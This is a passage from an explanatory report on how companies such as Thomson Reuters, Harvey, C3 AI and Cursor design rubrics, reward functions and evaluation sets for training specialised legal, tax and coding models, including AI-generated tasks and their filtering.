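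Some items cost little to build because the answers already existed. In one benchmark, the model reads two passages from court opinions and decides whether the second supports or contradicts the first. Judges had already recorded the answer by writing "see" or "contra" before the citation, so the experts only had to design the task. Many firms have similar records, such as a legal department's files showing which clauses its lawyers struck out.

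The research benchmark took more effort. Experts with over ten years' experience wrote most of its 53 legal and 48 tax questions, researching each one and revising it together with its rubric. The team required that a professional from the same field be able to apply every criterion without knowing the niche. For example, one question is how to tell, under Delaware law, whether an accountant who settles disputes over a company's purchase price acts as an expert or an arbitrator. The team rejected a criterion that required the answer only to describe the difference, and accepted one that required it to say that an expert may decide only a specific factual dispute within the expert's field.

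Each criterion is either required or merely helpful, and the helpful ones work as extra credit:

completeness = (required points earned + helpful points earned) ÷ (number of required criteria + helpful points earned)

An answer that meets six of eight required criteria scores 0.75. If it also meets two helpful ones, it scores 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, and if it meets none, it still scores 0.75. The scoring therefore gives a model some incentive to add optional detail without penalizing it for leaving that detail out.

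The experts also helped set the weights for the overall score. They read 72 reports and said which quality had most affected their impression of each. The resulting weights were roughly 40% for completeness, 35% for factuality, 20% for relevance and 5% for coherence. A firm could do this in a few days, and it is a better basis for weights than an engineer's guess.

To choose a judging method, the team compared grades from several methods with the marks four experienced lawyers gave on a set of legal questions. When a language model gave each answer a single overall grade, its grades had a correlation of only 0.35 with the lawyers' marks. The correlation was 0.78 for a judge that separately counted how many of the answer's claims were supported and how many required points it covered.

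### How Thomson's rewards work

The team used 25 rewards for reinforcement learning, eight from programs and 17 from LLM judges. For reasoning, drafting and commercial work, a judge marks four to six criteria from 1 to 7, and the score is their geometric mean. For marks of 7, 7, 7 and 1, the ordinary average is 5.5, but the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, is 4.3. Good prose therefore can't recover the points a contract loses for making no commercial sense. If the user asked for a draft and the model wrote something else, the score is zero.

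These rubrics cover only the quality of the reasoning, because a judge that can't look up the law can't reliably tell whether an answer states it correctly. To check correctness, the company used its own database. One program looks up every authority the model cites and calculates the share that exist. Another scores the variety of sources to discourage repeated citations. A report that cites one case twice and nothing else gets 1/√2, or about 0.71.

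A judge then compares each claim with the documents cited in the same paragraph. A claim scores 1 if a document supports it, 0.5 if the support is partial, 0.1 if it has no citation, 0.05 if the cited document is irrelevant, and 0 if the document contradicts it. The factuality reward is the average of these scores. Since an irrelevant citation scores lower than no citation, the model gains nothing by citing cases at random.

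During the first stage of reinforcement learning for the smaller Thomson model, the share of fully supported claims rose from 47% to 65%. The share without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%, and the share with an irrelevant citation fell from about 19% to 14%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding citations is easy to learn. The fall in irrelevant citations suggests that the model also learned to choose sources better, although the share of contradicted claims hardly changed.

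Few firms could copy this verifier, because few own a database of case law, but most have records that can support narrower checks. A legal department could use a program to check that every clause quoted in a memo appears in the agreement, and a finance team could use one to compare each figure with the ledger.

The team also measured how consistent its judges were, which matters most when the scores in a group are close. The same judge scored each answer several times, and the team compared the variation between answers with the variation in repeated scores for one answer:

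(signal ÷ noise)² = (variance of scores within a group ÷ variance of repeated scores for one answer) − 1

The four contract memos scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a sample variance of about 0.027. If the judge's repeated scores for a single memo had a variance of 0.01, the right-hand side would be 1.7 and the ratio about 1.3. A ratio of zero would mean the memos' scores differed only because the judge was inconsistent. In practice the calculation needs many tasks but no experts. The team used it to reject poor judge settings early, and found that it helped predict whether a reward would improve in training. A consistent judge can still be wrong, so the team also compared judges' scores with experts' preferences.

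### What the experts did

Thomson Reuters (2026) says hundreds of experts took part, from the design of the training objectives to the final tests. Without customers' records as a source of realistic requests, the team asked experts to write what they would ask an AI system in their daily work. It gave them little further guidance because that might make the requests artificial. Experts wrote only about their own fields, had to know what a correct answer would contain, and were not allowed to use language models. Public training data hardly covers the kind of requests they wrote.

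Experts who mark answers often disagree, and Chen and colleagues recommend a procedure for finding out why. Each expert first marks the same five to ten difficult examples alone. The group then discusses the differences and rewrites its guidelines, and a neutral expert settles any deadlock. After that, everyone marks the full set independently, and the group discusses only the disputed examples. The experts mark alone first because the most persistent person may win a discussion. Their specialties also matter, since a tax lawyer may be no help with securities law.

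The acknowledgements list a core group of 29 experts, nearly as large as the technical team. The experts found faults in data collection plans and proposed new training tasks, and some co-authored two published datasets. A vendor's contractors could in principle do the same, but they would need to stay with one project long enough to learn how the training works.

### What Thomson achieved and cost

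The table compares the larger Thomson model with the version of Qwen it started from. The figures come from Thomson Reuters and are percentages.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work, average of ten categories | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Harvey's legal benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Tax work, average of two categories | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| Legal research, completeness | 82 | 87 |
| Legal research, factuality | 85 | 83 |
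| Tax research, completeness | 63 | 75 |
| Tax research, factuality | 83 | 80 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |

Thomson scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on legal work as a whole. Its reports were more complete than those of the publicly available Qwen model but slightly less factual, which is surprising given how much of the reward design concerned factuality. Thomson Reuters had first retrained Qwen to change its political and other values, and that version scored only 71% for factuality in legal research. Chen and colleagues emphasise the subsequent recovery to 83%.

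In a blind comparison, 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 requests and compared Thomson's answers with those of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They preferred Thomson's answers in 53% to 62% of cases, depending on the rival, and the rival's in 29% to 33%. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the others could search the open web, so the comparison measures the whole product more than the training. On general requests, where the databases helped less, the editors preferred Thomson's answers to GPT-5.6 Terra's by only 43% to 40%.

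The technical team never had more than three dozen people or 368 Nvidia B200 processors. It finished the models three months after its first experiments with Qwen3.5. The final training run for the larger model took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, or about $5 for each of its roughly 88,000 processor-hours.

That run accounts for about 1% of the roughly $40 million that the company says it spent on development, including staff, computing, experts' pay and partnerships with vendors. Most of the money went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, told Lorica that the broader effort took two years. The company already had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and decades of carefully labelled content, and it had bought Safe Sign, whose staff formed part of the team. The $450,000 is therefore roughly what another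 run would cost a company that already had the research, infrastructure, staff and content.

Thomson handles only 5% to 10% of the model work in CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant for professionals. It is used mainly for Tabular Analysis, which runs up to 100 questions across as many as 10,000 documents. SiliconANGLE reports that it is the default model there, though administrators can choose another. CoCounsel still uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for much of the rest. This seems a sensible use of a specialised model, because small savings add up when the same task runs thousands of times.

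### Harvey's Tenet

Harvey already had a public benchmark of legal tasks when it decided to train a model. Its *Tenet Research Preview* describes the model, which was trained from Kimi K3. The training set had about 1,750 environments in the same form as the benchmark. Each gives the model a request of about 50 words, like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer. The legal problems are spread across several documents, alongside other files of little relevance. The model has to find the problems and write the finished documents, which can take more than 1,000 steps.

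Tasks have 50 criteria on average, and the largest have hundreds. Each criterion is pass or fail and applies to one file that the model must produce. The criteria cover facts, conclusions, citations and whether the model rated a risk as severe enough. The reward depends on the share of criteria met, a bonus for a perfect attempt and the number of legal issues solved. Counting solved issues presumably discourages the model from collecting easy points on every issue without finishing any.

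Harvey adjusted this reward in several ways. When the scores in a group were nearly equal, the judge marked the attempts again, which addresses the inconsistency that Thomson Reuters measured. Harvey also added a small term that favoured shorter documents, and it rewarded attempts that used less text to reach the same quality, since a model that reads and writes less is cheaper to run.

Harvey's training used about 150 Nvidia B300 processors over two months. If they all ran continuously, that comes to some 216,000 processor-hours, well over twice Thomson's final run. Harvey used LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but most of the work in this kind of training is producing and scoring the attempts, and Harvey's attempts were very long.

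On held-out tasks from Harvey's main benchmark, the all-pass rate almost doubled, rising by nine percentage points, which implies an increase from roughly 10% to 19%. Tenet came second overall. On the contract benchmark it came first, but the rate rose by only two points. That held-out set has 50 tasks, so two points equal one task, which gives a legal department little evidence of improvement.

Harvey also tested Tenet on Mercor's APEX-Agents, which it had not used in training, and reports a large gain over Kimi K3. Part of that gain came from Harvey's own agent program, which alone raised the untrained Kimi K3 from Mercor's published 58.8% to 67.5% on the legal tasks. On the hard part of another outside test of professional reasoning, Tenet scored 36.8% against Kimi K3's 36.0%, not a significant difference. As with Mercor's own training runs, the model seems to have become better at carrying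 out long tasks without learning much more law.

### What Harvey built and what it bought

Mercor and others supplied Harvey with tasks written by human experts, and with people to review and repair tasks written by AI models. Harvey says this help made training at such a scale possible. Fireworks worked with Harvey on the training and provided the platform for it. Harvey also thanks Snorkel AI for its part in building the models and environments. Harvey itself contributed the form of the tasks, the benchmark with its held-out tests, and the software in which the model works.

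This division of labour is reasonable for a company that knows what it wants to measure but can't spare hundreds of lawyers to write it down. The company gives up some confidentiality, but Harvey lost little because it had already published its benchmark.

Harvey followed the same pattern with three more specialised models, each with a different partner. Baseten helped with a model that searches the documents of a company up for sale, and training raised its criterion pass rate from 46.1% to 60.1%. Engram helped with a model that studies a law firm's past work, although the firm and its clients were invented. Applied Compute helped with a model that fills in large tables from up to 10,000 documents, and its citations scored 12.1 points above the best alternative at about a tenth of the cost per answer. Thomson Reuters, a competitor working separately, used its own model, Thomson, for almost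 exactly the same kind of repetitive document review.

Tenet was still a research model when Harvey described it, and the company said it needed more computing power to bring the work into its product.

### Software companies with an easier verifier

C3 AI sells software for building business applications. Its customers' developers write code in C3 AI's own language, which hardly appears in public training data. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 97 real programming tasks. The model fills in an empty function, and a program runs the code to see whether it works. General models that could search the documentation passed 11% of the tasks. With tools and more time they passed about 60%, but took two minutes per question. C3 AI's own model, Narwhal, passed 74%, answers in under a second and runs on one processor.

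C3 AI also used its records as Nadella recommends. Staff collected questions that Narwhal had answered badly in real use, wrote a rubric for them, and trained the model with an LLM judge. Its score on held-out questions rose from 65% to 83%, and its result on the programming tasks improved by six to eight points. Delgoshaie and colleagues found that the hardest part was defining what counts as correct, even for an output as easy to check as code. Clear rubrics produced the largest gains, and vague ones gave the model little to learn from.

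Cursor, which makes a code editor, built most of its training system itself. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2, which Cursor trained from Kimi K2.5, scored 61.3% on the company's private benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On a public programming benchmark, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, and the two scores listed for Kimi K2.5 are 65.1% and 73.0%. The much larger gain on the private benchmark could mean that it captures work public ones miss, or that the model has adapted to Cursor's software. For Cursor these are nearly the same, because it tests the model in the system it trains on, with the same setup customers get.

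Cursor and C3 AI have an advantage over law firms because they can quickly tell whether their models' output works. It either runs or fails, and people use it all day. A lawyer may not learn for years whether a liability clause was good enough.

### Open tools and training services

A firm no longer has to write all the software for this. Prime Intellect's open-source library, verifiers, packages a set of tasks with the program that runs the model and the scoring functions, and a firm can use the package for both testing and training. OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face introduced in 2025, gives environments a common set of commands, so a training program can start a task, send the model's next action and receive the result in the same way for a spreadsheet as for a mail system. Thomson Reuters built its environments in the format of Nvidia's NeMo Gym and ran most of its general tests in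 Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

A hosted training service provides the processors and updates the weights, while the customer supplies the tasks and the scoring. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the attempts and another recalculates how probable each word was. Small differences in their arithmetic can make training unstable, particularly in a very large model such as Kimi K3. Fireworks solved this problem, which many in-house teams could not have done, by designing the two programs together to keep the differences small.

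Some services provide the starting model too. Reddit used Amazon's Nova Forge to train a model for moderating its forums, and reports that it now misses fewer threats. But Nova Forge starts from Amazon's own models, so a customer gives up some of the independence that an open-weight model offers.

These tools don't connect a model to the firm's own systems. Thomson Reuters had to limit how much text its research tools returned, because long documents would have filled the model's context window. It also kept copies of documents that the model and judges had already requested. In one test run, these copies covered 98% of about 329,000 requests, and the rest went to the live service. A legal department has less to build, but it still needs a copy of its contract system so that a model in training can't alter real agreements.

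A firm that uses a library or a training service still has to decide for itself what a good memo contains. Software can run a rubric thousands of times, but the legal department has to decide whether a cap of eleven months' fees is a serious or a minor fault.

### Which firms can build alone

Most firms that employ experts can build an evaluation set, because the set can be small. C3 AI's has 97 tasks, and Thomson Reuters' legal research benchmark has 53 questions. Several lawyers and one engineer could write a set of that size for supplier contracts if the lawyers' managers let them spend the time on it.

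Training requires far more, and the companies best able to manage it alone are software makers like Cursor and C3 AI, which have engineers, a steady supply of usage records, and output that a program can check. Thomson Reuters comes close with its experts and content, but it worked with Imperial College London, a data specialist, and a cloud computing company, and spent part of its $40 million on vendors. A large bank or accounting firm might have enough experts and engineers to do the same. Harvey's arrangement is more realistic for most law firms and legal departments. Under it, the firm writes the criteria and held-out tests, buys additional tasks, and rents the training.

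A firm without its own experts is at a disadvantage even with the available tools. It can hire lawyers by the hour who know the law, but they won't know how much risk the firm accepts or which suppliers it can't do without. It also has nobody to notice errors in the rubrics it writes or buys.

A lack of usage data is easier to fix. Experts can write the requests they would normally make, as they did for Thomson, though they can only guess which mistakes a model will make most often. A firm without usage data can start by using an existing model for the work and having its staff record their corrections for a few months.

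## Having AI models write the tasks and verifiers

Experts' time limits how many tasks a firm can write or afford to buy. A lawyer who needs two hours to write each contract task would take a full working year to write a thousand, and the training runs at Mercor and Harvey used nearly 2,000. Both companies already have AI models do part of the writing. A firm can also have models write nearly everything, including the grading criteria.

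### The case for generation

Models can now produce every part of a task. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a short request, such as one for ten email-management tasks of medium difficulty, into instructions, working imitations of the software, the data inside them and the scoring rules. The system produced 1,040 environments in 18 hours, at about eight cents each in model fees. An LLM judge rated a smaller set of 104 generated tasks slightly clearer and more coherent than 104 written by people. The judge couldn't read the scoring code of the human-written tasks, which probably lowered their coherence rating, but the generated tasks were at least close to the human-written ones.

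Models can also produce professional material. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a speaker from Harvey says the company's lawyers have learned to use coding models to generate "incredibly realistic datasets" for training and testing. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, lists one project with 16,665 generated tasks and another with 7,882 environments built from 1,061 collections of work files.

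Besides producing many tasks, AI models let a firm generate new ones when its policy changes or a held-out set leaks, and match the tasks' difficulty to the model it is training. If the firm writes the tasks with an open-weight model on its own computers, no vendor needs to see the files.

A model that writes a task must also define what counts as a correct attempt, which is the hard part. If that definition is wrong, training passes the mistake on to another model. The main methods differ in where the right answer comes from.

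### Turning documents and records into tasks

The simplest source for a task is a document that already contains the answer. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) starts with web pages and PDFs. One model discards poor documents, and another labels each of the rest with a subject and three kinds of reader, so that a medical article can yield different questions for a doctor, a psychology student and a family caregiver. A model then writes the question, the reference answer and a weighted rubric in a single step. The facts come from the document, but the model selects which ones go into the rubric and sets their weights. The reference answer helps with this, since Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with rubrics written from a reference answer consistently did better than models trained with rubrics written without one.

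*ARES* produces questions that a model can answer without seeing the document, but a legal department usually wants a model that finds the answer in its files. In *KARL* (2026), the software company Databricks describes how to generate tasks that require this kind of search. A model receives a few example questions and a search tool, explores a document collection for up to 50 or 60 steps, and proposes eight questions with answers. After the system removes duplicates, the model attempts each remaining question several times without seeing the answer. The system drops questions that the model always or never gets right, and a second model checks the rest for ambiguity and wrong answers.

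Databricks uses the model it is training to write the questions. This can work because writing a question is easier than answering it. The model writes each question from passages it has already found, but when answering, it has only the question and must find the passages. After each round of training, the improved model writes the next set of questions.

Finished work is a richer source of tasks than reference documents. *WorkBorne* (2026) looks for files that someone used to make another file, and turns that step into a task. In the contract example, the inputs would be a supplier's draft and the contracting policy, and the output would be the version a lawyer marked up. The answer could remain in the folder, so for each output file the system must choose whether to copy it because it doesn't give away the solution, remove the finished answers from it, or leave it out. If it leaves a file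 out, the rubric can't require anything that appears only in that file.

Here the answer counted as correct is what the firm's own staff did, which no outside model could supply, but that isn't always what they should have done. For example, a lawyer may have accepted a low liability cap because the company urgently needed the supplier. If the file doesn't record that reason, training on the task will teach the model to accept low caps.

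Logs of AI use can supply tasks in a similar way. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes a program that sits between a firm's AI tools and the models behind them. The program records each exchange and what happened next, such as the user's reply or a change in another system. It removes sensitive details and applies access rules before anything reaches the training data, whereas many firms collect logs first and consider such rules later. People's reactions serve as the verdict on the model's work, but they are weaker evidence than a marked-up contract, because a lawyer who accepts a memo without reading it leaves much the same record as one who checked every clause.

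### Writing the check with the task

For work done in software, a model can write a program that checks the result. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) pairs each task on an imitation website with a program that completes the task, showing that it can be done, and then uses the result to set the condition for success. *AutoGym* (2026) specifies the valid solutions and the checks before it builds the environment. If the task came first, a person or a judge would have to work out the right answer afterwards.

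*AgentMercury* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) generates a whole company, with its records, software and rules, from a short description of a business. A rule might require a record in one system after an event in another. The software doesn't create that record automatically, so the model has to do it. Each rule appears as a policy document that the model must find and as a hidden database query that checks whether the model followed it. A legal department could do the same with a rule that a director must approve any liability cap below twelve months' fees.

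In such a world the answer is correct by construction because the generator made the rules, though they may be rules that no real company would adopt. A firm can reduce this risk by supplying its own policy as the starting point. The checks are also limited to what the records contain. A query can show that the director's approval is on record, but not whether the memo gave the director a good reason to refuse.

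### Deriving criteria from two answers

For memos and advice, models can find criteria by comparing a strong answer with a weak one. In *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), four capable models and the model in training answer the same question. Content that appears in the strong answers but not in the weak one becomes a criterion. Core points get a weight of 3 and optional points a weight of 1.

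Zhang and colleagues found that a question often needs revising before anyone writes a rubric for it. A request to explain machine learning, for example, has too many good answers for any rubric to cover. But when a model just narrows the question, it tends to invent a guideline or document for the question to refer to. No answer can then be right, and the rubric only tests whether the answering model refuses. Their system avoids this by taking one or two key points from strong answers and writing a realistic scenario that leads to them.

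They also want each criterion to contain the knowledge needed to apply it. "Reports that liability stops at three months' fees" meets this standard, while "correctly identifies the liability problem" leaves the judge to work out what the problem is. *OpenRubrics* (2025) instead derives general principles by comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one, and discards any criterion that mentions particular facts or names. General criteria suit a broad assistant, but specific criteria seem better for contract review, since the judge may know less about the policy than the lawyer who wrote it.

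With this method, the knowledge comes from the stronger models or from whoever preferred one answer to the other. The rubric leaves out anything that both answers miss. In the contract example, if the stronger model had also overlooked the absent data-protection schedule, comparing the two answers would not have produced that criterion.

### Letting a stronger model set the questions

A capable model can also write tasks for a smaller one and adjust them until they are useful for training. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, did this with court opinions and other public legal documents. Kimi K2.6 read a document and wrote a question and a rubric. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, tried the question five times, and a model about a hundred times larger tried it three times. Kimi then examined the scores and either accepted the question or suggested how to improve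 it. Accepted questions took five rounds on average, and about 7,800 documents yielded 2,800 questions.

The loop mattered because Kimi's first questions were too hard. The small model scored 16% on average, and on many questions at least four of its five attempts scored zero, which left little to learn from. After revision, the small model averaged 28%, while the large one stayed at about 70%. When Kulikov and colleagues used computer science papers, the first questions were so easy that the small model scored 68% and the large one 70%. A firm probably can't predict whether its first batch will be too hard or too easy, so it should try a few dozen tasks on the model it plans to train before generating thousands.

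An answer counts as correct here if it matches Kimi's reading of the court opinion. The large model's success suggests that a question is answerable, but it doesn't prove that the rubric states the law correctly, especially because Kimi also judged the attempts.

### Revising rubrics during training

Criteria stop being useful once every attempt meets them. *RARE* (2026) replaces them with checks on the remaining differences between attempts, such as whether a memo proposes wording that would meet the policy. The number of criteria and the maximum points stay the same, and the judge rescores the current answers before the model learns from them.

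*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds rubric criteria by comparing the model's current answers with those of an earlier version. The model that writes the criteria is told to base each new one on something in one of the answers and not to use its own knowledge. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a single model learns both to answer and to propose criteria. It is rewarded for criteria that pass a check and distinguish between answers, while the original rubric and the grader stay fixed.

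All three methods take new criteria from the output of the model being trained, so the rubric could drift towards what the model already does. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) try to prevent this by revising criteria only between stages of training. A revision may clarify the wording but not change the original requirement, and they keep it only if it brings the judge closer to a set of reference verdicts. On a medical test, their models scored 6 to 20 points higher than models trained with a fixed judge. The revisions account for only part of that gain, because the method also changes how the judge awards credit.

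### What training on generated tasks has achieved

The table shows four training runs on generated material. Scores are out of 100.

| Generated training material | Model trained | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 questions from legal documents (*Autodata*) | Qwen3.5-4B | Legal questions with expert rubrics | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| 7,488 search questions, then 12,707 more (*KARL*) | GLM 4.5 Air | Average of six document-search tests | 52.6 | 58.9 |
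| 8,000 rewritten chat questions (*QUBRIC*) | Qwen2.5-32B | Chinese legal reasoning | 54.0 | 62.8 |
| Tasks in 4,783 invented companies (*AgentMercury*) | Qwen3.5-4B | Work in business software | 12.3 | 15.7 |

The first result is the most useful to a law firm, because experts wrote the test's questions and rubrics and a different model, GPT-5, graded the answers. The small model outscored the untrained model a hundred times its size, which scored 40.4. About ten of the sixteen points came from questions that Kimi had written in a single attempt, and repeated revision added the other six. Even so, the trained model earned less than half the available points, and it only answered questions rather than searching a client's files or drafting documents.

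Databricks trained its model on two of the six kinds of search in its test. The average score rose by 14 points on those two and by 2.5 on the other four. One of the other four used notes from the company's own product managers, and its score rose from 33.4 to 35.7, but it had only 57 questions, too few to establish much. The result for the trained kinds is also mildly biased, because the generator took its example questions for one of them from the test itself, although the system then removed close copies. These results suggest that a firm should generate tasks from the kind of work it wants to improve and expect only modest gains elsewhere.

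Zhang and colleagues found a large improvement in legal work after training on general conversations. Scores rose most for drafting (12.6 points) and advice (10.7), and least for case analysis that required legal knowledge (3.2). The model seems to have learned to organise an argument better without learning much law, which is also the most likely explanation of Mercor's results. When Zhang and colleagues used rubrics for the original conversations without rewriting the questions, the score reached only 56.4. Each result comes from a single run.

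Training on the invented companies produced the smallest gain. It also raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 45.9 to 56.0, a much larger improvement than in business software, so it probably strengthened general reasoning more than any skill specific to business.

In *ARES*, a small Qwen model trained to imitate generated answers scored 35.8 on HealthBench, while the same model trained by reinforcement learning from generated rubrics scored 41.5. As in the earlier experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, training with the rubrics worked better than training on the answers. *ARES* used 101,847 tasks, far more than a legal department could write by hand.

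### Harvey's Review Table model

Harvey and Applied Compute used generated questions to train a table-filling model for Harvey's product. A lawyer writes a question for each column, and the model fills each cell with an answer and citations. Harvey had to invent realistic questions because it had no customer data to train on. Harvey's *Training Frontier Review Table Models With Applied Compute* explains how the two companies did this.

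They first collected public filings, contracts, emails and other documents, and selected a mix that resembled what customers were likely to upload. Leading AI models then wrote questions in the roles of various kinds of user. Other models, with full access to the documents and tools, worked out the answers, including when the right response was to say that a question didn't apply. Human experts compared different models' answers and checked their quality over several rounds.

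The reward has two parts. The base score, b, is the lower of the scores for correct content and correct format, so a wrong answer earns nothing however neat it is. Citation quality, q, is recall multiplied by precision. Recall is the share of the reference evidence that the model cited, and precision is the share of its citations that support the answer. The full formula is:

reward = b × (0.7 + 0.3q)

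If a correct answer cites all the right sentences and four times as many irrelevant ones, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2, so q is 0.2 and the reward is 0.76. With only the right citations, the same answer would get a reward of 1. A common alternative, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, would make q 0.33. Harvey chose the product because it penalizes irrelevant citations more heavily, while still giving a correct answer with poor citations most of the credit.

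Harvey and Applied Compute trained GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on this material. Besides the 12.1-point lead in citation quality at about a tenth of the cost per cell, Harvey reports that the trained model scored 90.3 on answer quality, compared with 86.7 for Claude Fable 5, the strongest alternative. GLM 5.2 scored about 84.5 before training, so training improved answer quality by about 6 points, compared with about 15 points for citations.

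The comparison is fair for this product but narrow. Every model ran with minimal reasoning because lawyers expect the table to fill quickly, and the closed models might have scored higher with more time. The saving was 54.8% against Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper rival. Harvey also wrote the test without seeing what customers ask. When it evaluated an earlier change to the same product, it had former practising lawyers write the queries because it had not seen customers' questions. A firm that reviews its own contracts has an advantage because it can look at the questions its staff ask the tool.

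### Filtering what the models write

Much of the material that models generate is useless and needs to be filtered out. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the web tasks a model had generated could be completed. Training on the unfiltered tasks gave weak results, because the model often failed due to faults in the tasks. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed faults that blocked a task partway through, and a single review by a language model still missed many faults.

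A better system checks several things separately. *ClawEnvKit* first checks for contradictions, such as a safety rule that forbids an action the scoring requires. It then checks that everything in the original request appears in the task and, where necessary, in the scoring. Finally, it checks for impossible demands, such as a request to fetch tomorrow's emails. It discards the task after three failed repairs. *AutoEnv* (2025) adds a test with two models of known ability. If the weaker model consistently scores higher, the scoring is probably faulty, and the system drops the environment.

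Other filters check whether a question gives away its answer. Kulikov and colleagues had an AI agent improve the instructions for writing computer science questions over more than a hundred rounds, which raised the share of usable questions from 62% to 80%. The agent added a rule to rewrite any question that someone could answer by rephrasing the background text. It also removed criteria that deducted points for errors, because they often did so wrongly and lowered the strong model's score. *ARES* kept such criteria, which make up about a quarter of its total.

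Difficulty filters are the most important filters for reinforcement learning and the easiest to misuse. Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks that the untrained model passed between 20% and 50% of the time. Databricks dropped tasks that the model always or never solved, partly because a question that nobody answers correctly may have a wrong reference answer. But such a question may also test something the model badly needs to learn. In the contract example, this filter would drop a task about the missing schedule, since no memo mentioned that it was missing. The department should have a lawyer read the tasks that no attempt passes before deleting them. The filter also can't detect a wrong reference answer when the model solving the task makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it, because some attempts will match that answer.

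### What experts still review

The research projects in the table used models to do almost all the checking of individual tasks. Companies that sell professional work keep people involved, as Harvey did for Review Table and Tenet. The Harvey speaker at Sequoia Capital said that synthetic data was a way to get started but "isn't good enough" on its own. In finance, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a benchmark for share offerings in which models propose and refine the rubrics before experts give final approval.

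Editing a draft rubric takes experts less time than writing one from scratch, but only if the draft is good. According to *Rubricon* (2026), carelessly generated rubrics leave out important points, combine separate ones or are too general to be useful. It also raises the problem, which few developers test for, that a rubric may score answers incorrectly when they come from a later and better model than the one that wrote it. The experts' editing would then soon be wasted. A firm can test for this by keeping a few dozen rubrics and having a lawyer check the scores they give to a new model's answers.

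A legal department could start by giving the generator its policy and its marked-up contracts. If the model then generated 2,000 tasks and a lawyer spent ten minutes on each of 200, the review would take about 33 hours. A sample of that size would reveal common faults, such as a misread clause in the policy, but miss most of the rare ones. The department could correct the instructions for the faults it found and generate the set again. The lawyers should therefore write the held-out set themselves or check all of it. If the same model generated both the training set and the held-out set, a mistake it made consistently would appear in both, and a model that learned the mistake in training would score higher on the test for repeating it.

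## Whether professional work still needs specifications written by people

A lawyer must know what a good memo contains to correct generated contract tasks. The argument for specifications written by people is that experts have to supply this knowledge because programs and language models cannot.

### The argument for people

Professional work rarely has an answer that a program can check. No program can check whether a memo gives a board the right advice about a takeover, and several different memos could be good. Someone therefore has to specify in advance what a good memo contains.

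Whether an answer is good also depends on standards that the user doesn't state. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years but doesn't mention an interest rate. People who wrote criteria for this request wanted the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. A model's criteria checked only the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% beat one that asked. Professional standards are even harder to guess, because a request to review a supplier's contract doesn't specify how much risk the company will accept.

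The remaining premise is that a model can't reliably mark errors it can't detect. In his talk for Sequoia Capital, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, compared relying on a model for this to asking people to grade their own homework. He said Claude Fable can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes when the aim is to improve Fable itself. It might get "half of them right and half wrong", which he considers too much noise for training. Foody gave that estimate as a rough guess in reply to a question, and his company sells criteria written by people.

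A rubric with only half its criteria sound can still be useful for training, depending on how the other half go wrong. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, five of them sound, and that a good memo meets four of the sound ones while a poor memo meets one. If the two memos do equally well on the unsound criteria, the good memo still scores 0.3 higher and training moves the model in the right direction. The lead disappears only if the poor memo meets at least three more of the unsound criteria than the good one. If each memo independently had an even chance of meeting each unsound criterion, that would happen about 5% of the time. A consistent bias towards something such as length or confident wording would do far more damage.

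Foody also allowed for exceptions. Mathematics and code often have answers that a program can check. In cyber defence, one model can attack what another defends. A model weaker than Kimi K3 can also learn from tasks that K3 writes. A laboratory training the strongest model has no stronger one to write its rubrics, but a firm training an open-weight model usually does. The small model in the *Autodata* experiment, for example, learned from rubrics that Kimi K2.6 had written. For such a firm, the better reason to involve experts is that they know the company's unstated standards, which no outside model has seen.

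### Software, where people had already written the tests

In *There is no posttraining data commons*, Hall (2026) explains that AI agents became useful in programming first because most other professions leave no usable record of everything a training task needs. Software projects keep every version of their code, discuss problems in writing, use standard tools, and store automatic tests that show whether a change works.

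Even so, few of these records make good tasks. SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, began with a little over 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 of them, about one in eight, had a written problem, an accepted solution and a changed test. About 80% of those no longer ran properly, which left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original changes.

OpenAI later hired 93 experienced developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious faults. Their work produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a further audit of 138 of those tasks, which one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, had serious faults. Roughly one in six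 of the 500 tasks was therefore faulty even after expert review.

SWE-Bench Pro, a successor, has the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. It traces many of the faults to the original tests, which developers wrote to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. A model that hasn't seen the discussion may fail the tests with a different but valid solution.

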